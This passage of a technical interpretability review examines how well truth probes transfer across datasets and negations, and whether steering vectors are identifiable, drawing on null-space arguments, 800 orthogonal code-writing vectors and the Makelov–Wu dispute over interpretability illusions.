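| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.660 | 0.905 |

In the five instruction-tuned models, joint training restored much or most of the transfer to data the probe wasn't trained on, which is good evidence of a shared signal. It barely helped in the GPT-2 models. These are all small and not instruction-tuned, so the comparison doesn't show whether size or instruction tuning explains the difference. There was also less signal to find in GPT-2, where probes trained directly on the three datasets averaged only about 0.65.

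On another dataset, HaluEval, probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.47, while probes trained on HaluEval itself reached about 0.98. Cho and colleagues report an absolute cosine of 0.08 between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions and call them essentially orthogonal. But if the two probes were unrelated, the TruthfulQA probe would have an AUROC of 0.5 on HaluEval. By the formulas above, an AUROC of 0.18 corresponds to an r of about −0.54. Dividing by the HaluEval probe's r, about 0.83, gives a covariance-weighted cosine of about −0.65. At least one of these pairs of probes must therefore have disagreed systematically on HaluEval's data, which the ordinary cosine does not show.

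Azizian and colleagues also left each task out of training in turn, and their joint probes still did much worse than probes trained on the omitted task. This may be partly because their probes predicted whether the model's own answer was right, whereas Cho and colleagues supplied the answers. In one comparison on common-sense questions, Cho and colleagues' detector for Qwen2-7B had an AUROC of 0.957 on supplied answers and 0.688 on answers the model had generated. When a model makes a mistake, its activations may often contain no sign of it, in which case no probe direction could detect the mistake.

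How well a probe transfers also depends on how it is fitted. Cho and colleagues first reduced the activations to five dimensions with partial least squares, which finds directions whose scores have high covariance with the labels. In Qwen2-7B, a probe trained this way on TruthfulQA scored 0.64 on science questions, compared with 0.50 for a probe on all 3,584 dimensions. An earlier forum post, *How well do truth probes generalise?*, trained about 1,500 probes on 18 datasets in Llama-2-13B-chat. Linear discriminant analysis, which uses the direction Σ⁻¹δ, was more accurate than the difference of means δ on the dataset it was trained on but less accurate on others. The probe that transferred best used the difference of means.

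That post's overall conclusion was fairly optimistic. Of the probes in the middle and later layers, 36% recovered more than 80% of the accuracy of the best probe trained on the target dataset. A commenter pointed out that this standard is uneven. If the best probe on a hard dataset is right 60% of the time, random guessing, which is right 50% of the time, recovers 83% of its accuracy.

### Perfect on statements, reversed on negations

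Truth probes trained on affirmative sentences fail most sharply on sentences containing "not". In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new sentences of this kind. But on sentences such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes in layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they almost always ranked false negations above true ones. By the middle layers, the probes worked on both kinds of sentence.

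This mistake was possible because the training data contained only affirmative sentences. Let y be +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, and let p be +1 for affirmative sentences and −1 for negated ones. Suppose the activation contains one signal proportional to y and another proportional to y·p, which for these sentences is positive when the city is in the country named. On affirmative sentences p is always 1, so the training data doesn't determine which signal the probe uses, as in the two-copy example. On negated sentences the second signal has the opposite sign, so a probe that relies on it labels true sentences as false and false sentences as true.

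Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the variance related to truth each direction explained. At layer 7, the direction that flips with negation explained about 38%, and the direction that doesn't flip explained about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers the direction that doesn't flip explained more. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences can help a probe find the direction that doesn't flip, but only at layers where the model has already computed that signal.

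Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute failures on negation to the model rather than to the probe. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUROC above 0.5, which is chance level, as success. They used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two signals equally strong, so some of the failures in that model might have disappeared a few layers later.

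Wording can produce a similar reversal without a language model. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on only the wording of city statements and tested it on their negations, where its accuracy was 0.35. But wording does not explain the successful transfers in Marks and Tegmark's study. A wording-only classifier trained on comparisons of numbers had an accuracy of 0.49 on statements about Spanish translations, while the probes in both the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models reached 0.97.

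The prompt also affects the direction a probe learns. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, probes for simple facts became almost orthogonal to those trained without this instruction. Different wordings of the instruction gave similar directions. The instructions also helped probes trained on two-step arithmetic generalize to simple facts, with an average AUROC of 0.96, but they did not help probes generalize to harder tasks. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country scored 0.57 on the same task with five cities, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on the five-city task.

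### General and specific directions

Ying and colleagues propose that truth directions lie on a spectrum, with some shared by every kind of truth, some by a few kinds, and some specific to one. To separate these directions, they adapted INLP into a procedure called Stratified INLP.

The first step is to run INLP on all the datasets together, which gives a set of mutually orthogonal general directions. The second is to run it on groups of datasets that still have something in common, such as definitional, empirical and fictional statements. Once little shared information is left, INLP is run on each dataset separately. These last directions are orthogonal to the general ones because the earlier directions have already been projected out.

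The first general direction had accuracies from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on a dataset about concealed insider trading, and the next four also worked across the datasets. Most of the specific directions were accurate on their own dataset and close to chance on the others. An ordinary probe trained on one dataset would not have found these directions, because it combines general and specific signals.

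The number of directions at each level should not be taken as a fact about the model, because the reported counts differ. The main description has five directions for all datasets, then three and six for smaller groups, and four for each dataset. The detailed results use five, three, four and ten before the dataset-specific directions. Even if the counts matched, five accurate orthogonal directions would not imply five notions of truth, just as Roger's twenty probes did not imply twenty.

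The specific directions are more interesting. They fail to transfer partly because the earlier stages removed whatever did transfer, but the procedure did not guarantee that any accurate directions would remain. These directions might encode a kind of truth found only in one dataset, or just a quirk of its wording. A language model wrote four of the five main datasets, and Ying and colleagues warn that this could have introduced spurious features. A wording-only baseline like the one in *How High Is 0.6?* would help distinguish between the two explanations.

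A second experiment used LEACE to erase one type of truth at a time. New probes for the remaining types still classified their own data perfectly, but they now transferred to only some types. LEACE removes only one direction for a two-class concept, so this result shows that the types' differences of means are not all parallel, which fits a spectrum better than a single truth direction.

### One dimension or eight

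Cho and colleagues argue that correctness occupies a subspace of 2 to 8 dimensions. They varied the probe's number of partial-least-squares dimensions and found that accuracy on TruthfulQA peaked in that range for all 11 models. In GPT-2, AUROC was 0.718 with one dimension, 0.758 with three and 0.621 with 32. They reason that extra dimensions would not have made the probe worse if the signal were spread over many directions.

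A linear probe inside an eight-dimensional subspace is still a single direction in the full space. Partial least squares with k components restricts the weight vector to combinations of δ, Σδ, …, Σᵏ⁻¹δ, so each extra component allows a closer approximation to the least-squares direction Σ⁻¹δ but also more overfitting. The best k depends on the spread of the noise and the number of labels, much as the best ridge penalty does. With two classes, the means always differ along one line, but the best k can still exceed 1. A simpler test on Qwen2-7B supports this reading, since the peak for TruthfulQA moved from 5 dimensions to 12 when the experimental protocol changed.

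Cho and colleagues also erased correctness with a method that deletes one direction, and AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51 in all five models tested. This shows that the direction matters for detection but, as they point out, it can't determine how many dimensions carry the concept, because one deletion is enough to erase any two-class concept. In the earlier example with twenty noisy copies of y, deleting the difference of means left only noise, just as it would if a single coordinate carried y. After 32 rounds of INLP on the same models, AUROC was still between 0.58 and 0.75, so counting deletions could have suggested that more than 32 dimensions carry correctness.

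They therefore rest the claim on distributed alignment search (DAS), which worked best with one to five dimensions. Even this evidence is thin, because the largest gain over one dimension was 0.011, in GPT-2, and one dimension was best in GPT-2 Large. They also ran the search on stored activations and optimized the effect of swaps on a classifier's prediction rather than on the language model's output. The result therefore bounds how many dimensions the classifier needs, and one is nearly enough.

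### Steering along general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by adding a fixed multiple of a truth direction to its activations at layer 15. On 1,024 factual questions, they measured how much this changed the log-probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The average change was +0.05 for the specific directions and −0.07 for the general one. They conclude that specific directions steer better and that general ones may be useful only for monitoring.

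These effects are small. If the model initially gave the correct answer three times the probability of the wrong one, a change of +0.05 would raise the ratio to 3.15 and a change of −0.07 would lower it to 2.80. The changes were larger, about +0.10 and −0.11, on questions where the model was most confident, and close to zero where it favoured the wrong answer. So steering strengthened or weakened answers the model already preferred and did little to correct its mistakes.

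The test also favoured the specific directions, because it consisted of factual questions and most of those directions came from datasets of factual statements. The general direction had to fit sycophantic lying as well. Ying and colleagues offer this explanation, and it fits the finding that the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. A test on sycophantic answers might well have reversed the ranking.

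The general direction affected the output at least as much as the average specific one, but with the wrong sign for these questions. Steering along it gave −0.07, and since the effect of a small step is roughly proportional to the step, steering the opposite way would probably have given about +0.07. Steering along the general direction raised the probability of both answers, but it raised that of the wrong answer more. Without results for random directions of the same length, it is hard to say how much of the effect of either direction has to do with truth.

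Cho and colleagues compared steering with probes trained on TruthfulQA to steering with random directions. In Qwen2-7B, moving from the most negative to the most positive steering setting lowered the error rate on held-out TruthfulQA questions from 61% to 52% with the learned direction, while a random direction changed it by less than one point. In five other models, the learned direction lowered the error rate by 2.8 to 10.0 points. They did not steer with these directions on other datasets, or with the jointly trained probes that transferred much better.

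## Steering vectors that differ in direction and agree in effect

When several probe directions decode a concept equally well, intervening with them may not single one out, because different directions can have the same effect. Suppose we measure the effect with a single number, such as a score for how formal the model's answer is. A small steering vector v changes that number by about g·v, where g is the number's gradient with respect to the activation. Adding any vector orthogonal to g leaves g·v unchanged, so in a d-dimensional activation space, a given effect fixes only the component of v along g and leaves the other d − 1 dimensions free. Requiring vectors to have the same effect on more of the model's output should narrow the choice, but only experiments can show by how much.

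### More than 800 vectors that write code

The forum post *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* (2024) gives an early example from Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small language model with 2,048-dimensional activations. The post starts with a vector of length 7 that made the model answer questions in Python code when added at layer 8. This vector came from an earlier method that uses no labels and searches for vectors of fixed length that change later activations as much as possible.

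The next stage was a search for other vectors with the same effect. Let m(θ) be the model's layer-16 activation under steering with θ, averaged over token positions, and let θ₀ be the original vector. Gradient descent adjusted θ to bring m(θ) close to m(θ₀). After each step, the algorithm projected θ onto the subspace orthogonal to θ₀ and to every vector found so far.

The search produced 1,558 vectors before their lengths began to shrink towards zero. Roughly the first 800 mostly made the model write code, occasionally in other languages such as JavaScript. On one test prompt, the model's next-token probabilities stayed very close to those under the original vector until about the 700th. But the new vectors had lengths of about 20, much longer than the original. When the author shortened some of them to 7, they no longer produced code.

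One commenter suggested that there is a single "code" direction and that each vector contains a little of it, much as Roger's twenty truth probes could all detect one variable. By the same bound as for those probes, 800 orthogonal vectors could share a cosine with the code direction of at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. At length 20, each would have a component of about 0.7 along it. The original vector would have the same component if its cosine with that direction were 0.1. This explanation accounts for both the number of vectors and their length.

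However, if the vectors work because they share a component, their average should work too, because averaging keeps that component in full. The average of the first 20 produced no code. Another commenter pointed out that averaging 20 orthogonal vectors of length 20 gives a vector of length only 4.5, and the averages did produce code when the author scaled them back up. The effect therefore depends on more than the component along one direction, and no purely linear account can explain it.

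The post offers two other explanations. The model may store common features redundantly, or the vectors may be adversarial, pushing the activations far from anything the model normally computes. The vectors' unusual lengths favour the adversarial explanation. As evidence for redundancy, the author noted that the search seemed to find fewer vectors for rarer behaviours, such as answering like an alien species, but reported in the comments finding about 800 for those behaviours too. A better test would be to check whether any of these vectors are strongly present in the activations when the model writes code without steering. The author proposes this test but does not run it.

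### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that this kind of ambiguity is unavoidable. Let o be the model's logits, the scores that it converts into next-token probabilities, and let J be the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of o with respect to the activation h. For a small steering strength α,

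o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv.

If Jv₀ = 0, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect to first order. The vectors v₀ with this property form the null space of J, whose dimension is d − rank(J). If the null space contains any nonzero vector, infinitely many steering vectors with different directions have the same first-order effect as v.

The algebra is correct, but applying it to a real model requires a null space that is the same for every prompt, because the paper counts two steering vectors as equivalent only if they give the same output on all prompts.

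Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea at a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, v was the difference of means over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts. They steered with v and with v + u, where u was a random unit vector orthogonal to v, and used separate classifiers to score the trait in the model's text. They report effect sizes as Cohen's d, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. By convention, a d below 0.2 is negligible.

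With 10 random vectors per trait, the average effect size of adding u was between 0.06 and 0.19 for every trait and model. With 50, it ranged from 0.08 to 0.29, and it exceeded 0.2 for three of the ten combinations of trait and model.

### Does the Jacobian have a null space?

J has a row for each of more than 100,000 tokens and a column for each of the d dimensions, of which there are a few thousand. Because it has more rows than columns, its shape doesn't guarantee that its null space contains any nonzero vectors. Its rank can equal d, as the paper's appendix acknowledges, and then the null space contains only the zero vector.

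The paper estimates the null space from a different matrix, the covariance of activations recorded on 200 prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath counted the singular values above 0.01, finding between 57 and 63 for Llama and between 116 and 139 for Qwen, and treated the remaining directions as having no effect on the output. But the covariance measures how much the activations vary along a direction, not how strongly the output responds to it. The covariance of 200 activations also has rank at most 199, so this method would classify at least 95% of a 4,096-dimensional space as null in any model. The paper acknowledges that it did not verify that the low-variance subspace coincides with the subspace that has no effect on the output.

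Direct measurements suggest that models have many directions that affect the output weakly, but few or none that have no effect on it. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, computed exact Jacobians for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value was between about a hundred and a few million, so no layer completely removes a direction. Across all the layers together, however, the response is concentrated in a few directions. The effective rank, a measure of how many directions share most of the response, was 6.7 out of 4,096. In OLMo 3 7B, the effective rank fell from about 326 before training to about 42 after, so training causes much of the concentration.

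*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly a model's predicted probabilities respond to a small step δ in its activations. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, a standard measure of how much a distribution has changed, is about ½ δᵀGδ, where G is a matrix computed from the model's derivatives. In GPT-2 Small, the eigenvalues of G fell by more than six orders of magnitude within the first few hundred directions, so a step along one of the weaker directions must be about a thousand times as long as a step along the strongest to change the predictions equally.

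The argument therefore still holds approximately. Adding a vector of moderate length along a weak direction changes the output very little, but a long enough vector can change it substantially.

One direction is very close to null. The last normalization in Llama and Qwen discards the overall size of the final activation, so a change in h that only rescales that activation leaves the logits the same. The proof requires only one null direction, but this one depends on the final activation, so it differs from prompt to prompt.

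### Do all prompts share it?

The proof treats the Jacobian J as a fixed matrix, although J depends on the prompt. A vector that is equivalent to v on every prompt must differ from v by a vector in the null space of every prompt's Jacobian. Each new prompt can shrink the intersection of these null spaces. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that the intersection will not shrink if all prompts affect the same small set of output dimensions. Their illustration for Qwen assumes, without measuring it, that every prompt has the same 139 active dimensions.

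The available evidence points the other way. Makelov and colleagues checked the weights of GPT-2 Small and found no subspace of the residual stream after layer 8 that has no effect on any later component. In *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) estimated the effective rank of JᵀJ averaged over prompts in Gemma-2-2B as about 1,990 out of 2,304. This average has a null direction only where every prompt's Jacobian does, so a rank that high would mean that the output is sensitive to different directions on different prompts, and that few directions have no effect on any prompt. The estimate is only weak support, because it is indirect and its 95% interval runs from 545 to 5,130, well above the 2,304 dimensions available.

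### What adding a random vector tests

The vector v + u contains all of v. Venkatesh and Kurapath don't report the length of v, but if it were 5, adding a unit vector would turn it by only 11 degrees. Even a u as long as v would turn it by only 45 degrees. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether steering still works when the vector is slightly disturbed.

The result also does not require a null space. To first order, adding u changes the trait score by g·u, and a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine of 1/64 with the gradient g, so the score would hardly change even if J had full rank. The reported effect sizes are also close to the average of about 0.11 that noise alone would produce with 100 independently sampled outputs in each condition.

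The logits are a much better place to look for a null space, and the paper's appendix reports them. Here u had the same length as v. The table shows how far v moved the logits from their unsteered values and how much further adding u to v moved them.

| Trait | Qwen: change from v | Qwen: further change from u | Llama: change from v | Llama: further change from u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 119.1 | 64.4 |
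| Politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 116.9 | 98.7 |
| Sentiment | 67.6 | 62.8 | 87.7 | 61.8 |
| Truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 | 206.0 | 121.3 |
| Agreeableness | 75.7 | 64.6 | 120.0 | 85.0 |

The further change was between 54% and 105% of the change from v itself, whereas it would be about zero if u were in the null space. So the random vectors did affect the output, but not in a way that the trait classifiers detected.

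Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasize a different comparison, in which adding u to v changed the logits 27 to 53% less than replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But the replacement both removes v and adds another vector. If these two changes are roughly orthogonal, the squares of their sizes add. For formality in Llama, this predicts a distance of √(119.1² + 64.4²), or about 135, and the reported distance is 137. The same calculation comes within 15% of the reported distance in all ten cases, so the comparison is not evidence that u is special.

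Another of the paper's experiments found a clear difference between v and v + u on prompts similar to those used to extract v, with effect sizes of about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisier classifier scores for these traits. However, extra noise should usually make the effect size smaller, because it increases the standard deviation in the denominator.

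### Two methods and an arbitrary sign

A more demanding experiment compared two ways of extracting a vector from the same prompts, the difference of means and the first principal component of the activations. The cosine between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, but the difference in trait scores always had an effect size below 0.27. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and the effect size was 0.19.

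Equal scores are weak evidence that two vectors agree in effect if neither had much effect. The paper states that steering reliably shifted the traits, but it gives no effect sizes relative to no steering. The logit distances don't establish that the effects were large either, because even the largest change, 206, amounts to a typical change of about 0.6 per logit when spread over more than 100,000 tokens.

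The arbitrary sign of the principal component is another reason for doubt. The component marks the line of greatest variance, and either direction along that line is equally valid. For small steps, steering with the component and with its negative should have opposite effects. If the difference of means had strong effects, the component could match them only if its sign happened to be right for all ten combinations of trait and model. Either the researchers chose the signs by a rule they don't describe, or many of the effects were small.

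### Equal on the target, different elsewhere

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) gives better evidence that different vectors can steer about equally well. For each of 36 datasets about a model's behaviour and personality, Braun built steering vectors for Llama-2-7B-Chat from seven types of prompt. The vectors for the same behaviour pointed in clearly different directions but performed similarly, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Braun measured the steering effects directly, so the similarity isn't simply a shared lack of effect. However, the vectors were similar only on average. Each vector's effect varied considerably between inputs, and two vectors with the same average effect could still affect different inputs.

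Steering at several layers allows even more combinations of vectors to have the same effect, because a vector at one layer can compensate for a different vector at an earlier one. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) compared methods for imitating the effect of a prompt. Methods that steered at all layers learned vectors with low cosine similarity to one another, even in layers where their activations closely matched those the prompt produced. Vectors from single-layer methods were more similar to one another but nearly orthogonal to the all-layer vectors.

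Vectors with the same effect on a concept can still have different side effects, and Wang and colleagues use this to choose between them. Let q be the gradient of the concept score. Many steps δ satisfy q·δ = ρ, where ρ is the desired change. Among these, they look for the one that changes the model's predictions least, which means minimizing ½ δᵀGδ. Setting the derivative to zero with a Lagrange multiplier gives Gδ proportional to q, so

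δ = ρ G⁻¹q / (qᵀG⁻¹q)

when G is invertible. In practice, G is so close to singular that they add a small multiple of the identity matrix to it first. If the model were equally sensitive in every direction, δ would simply point along q.

They tested this on changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs", and compared methods only where both changed the concept by the same amount. In GPT-2 Small, five existing steering methods produced a median divergence in the predictions for unrelated tokens that was 1.4 to 6.5 times as large as their own method did. In the early and middle layers of two 8-billion-parameter models, it was 1.8 to 3.6 times as large. Measuring only the verb form would not have distinguished these vectors.

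Adding a second criterion can therefore single out a direction, but the researcher chooses that criterion. The direction for the same concept also varies with the activation, because G and q depend on it, so the method recomputes the direction as the activation changes.

### A pathway the model does not normally use

Makelov and colleagues' warning about misleading interchanges, discussed earlier as a weakness of DAS, applies here too. They illustrate it with a small network that takes a number x as input, has hidden activation h = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Only the third coordinate carries the signal, because the first has no effect on the output and the second, which would have one, is always zero.

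An interchange along (1, 1, 0)/√2 copies the value along that direction from a source x′ into a run on x. The activation becomes ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), and the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′. An interchange along (0, 0, 1) gives the same output, although the two directions are orthogonal. The interchange along (1, 1, 0)/√2 takes the difference between the inputs from the first coordinate and moves it into the second.

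Steering by adding a multiple of (0, 1, 0) to the activation changes the output, even though no input moves the activation in that direction. Some of the 800 coding vectors may work this way, which would be consistent with their unusual length.

Makelov and colleagues then found the effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to someone, where the right answer is "Mary". To do this, it tracks which name came first. The researchers used DAS to find a direction for this information inside an MLP, a part of the layer that processes each position separately. The MLP's 3,072 hidden values pass through a matrix with only 768 outputs. Unlike the full Jacobian, this matrix must have a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions, and it is the same for every prompt.

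Swapping the MLP's activation along the direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. When the researchers removed the part of the direction in the null space, which cannot affect the output by itself, the reduction was only 13.5%. Swapping the MLP's entire activation slightly strengthened the preference for the correct name. They also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, which is strong evidence that the method doesn't depend on anything the MLP had learned.

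Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to calling this an illusion. They consider it an ordinary property of distributed representations, because activations naturally vary along directions that the next matrix maps to zero. They show that removing the null-space component of (0, 0, 1) in the toy network also weakens its effect. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, the output becomes 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test even the direction that carries the signal would be an illusion.

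That calculation uses the shortened vector left after the removal. Scaling the vector back to length one, as in an ordinary interchange, makes the output 5 again. The same is true of the misleading direction, because the network has a single output and only one direction in the hidden layer can affect that output. The test therefore can't distinguish between the two directions in the toy network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial there, since rotating the hidden coordinates can give the misleading direction the role of the third coordinate.

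Wu and colleagues also regard the search for the MLP direction as a failure, because the direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in the original paper that several components often contribute to one answer, so a large shift in preference matters even if one component can't change the answer alone. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that the directions in a separate experiment on factual recall probably don't generalize, because Makelov and colleagues fitted each one to a single pair of facts. That objection doesn't apply to the experiment with names, which used new names and sentence templates for testing.

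Both groups found a much better direction in the residual stream after the same layer. Interchanges along it changed the answer in 74.8% of cases for Makelov and colleagues and about 70% for Wu and colleagues. Removing the part that has no effect on the relevant attention heads made little difference. Makelov and colleagues also computed a second direction from the gradient of those heads' attention scores, without optimizing the model's answers. Interchanges along this direction changed the answer in 45.1% of cases. The two well-supported directions were 39 degrees apart (a cosine of 0.78), even though the researchers knew which components read the information.
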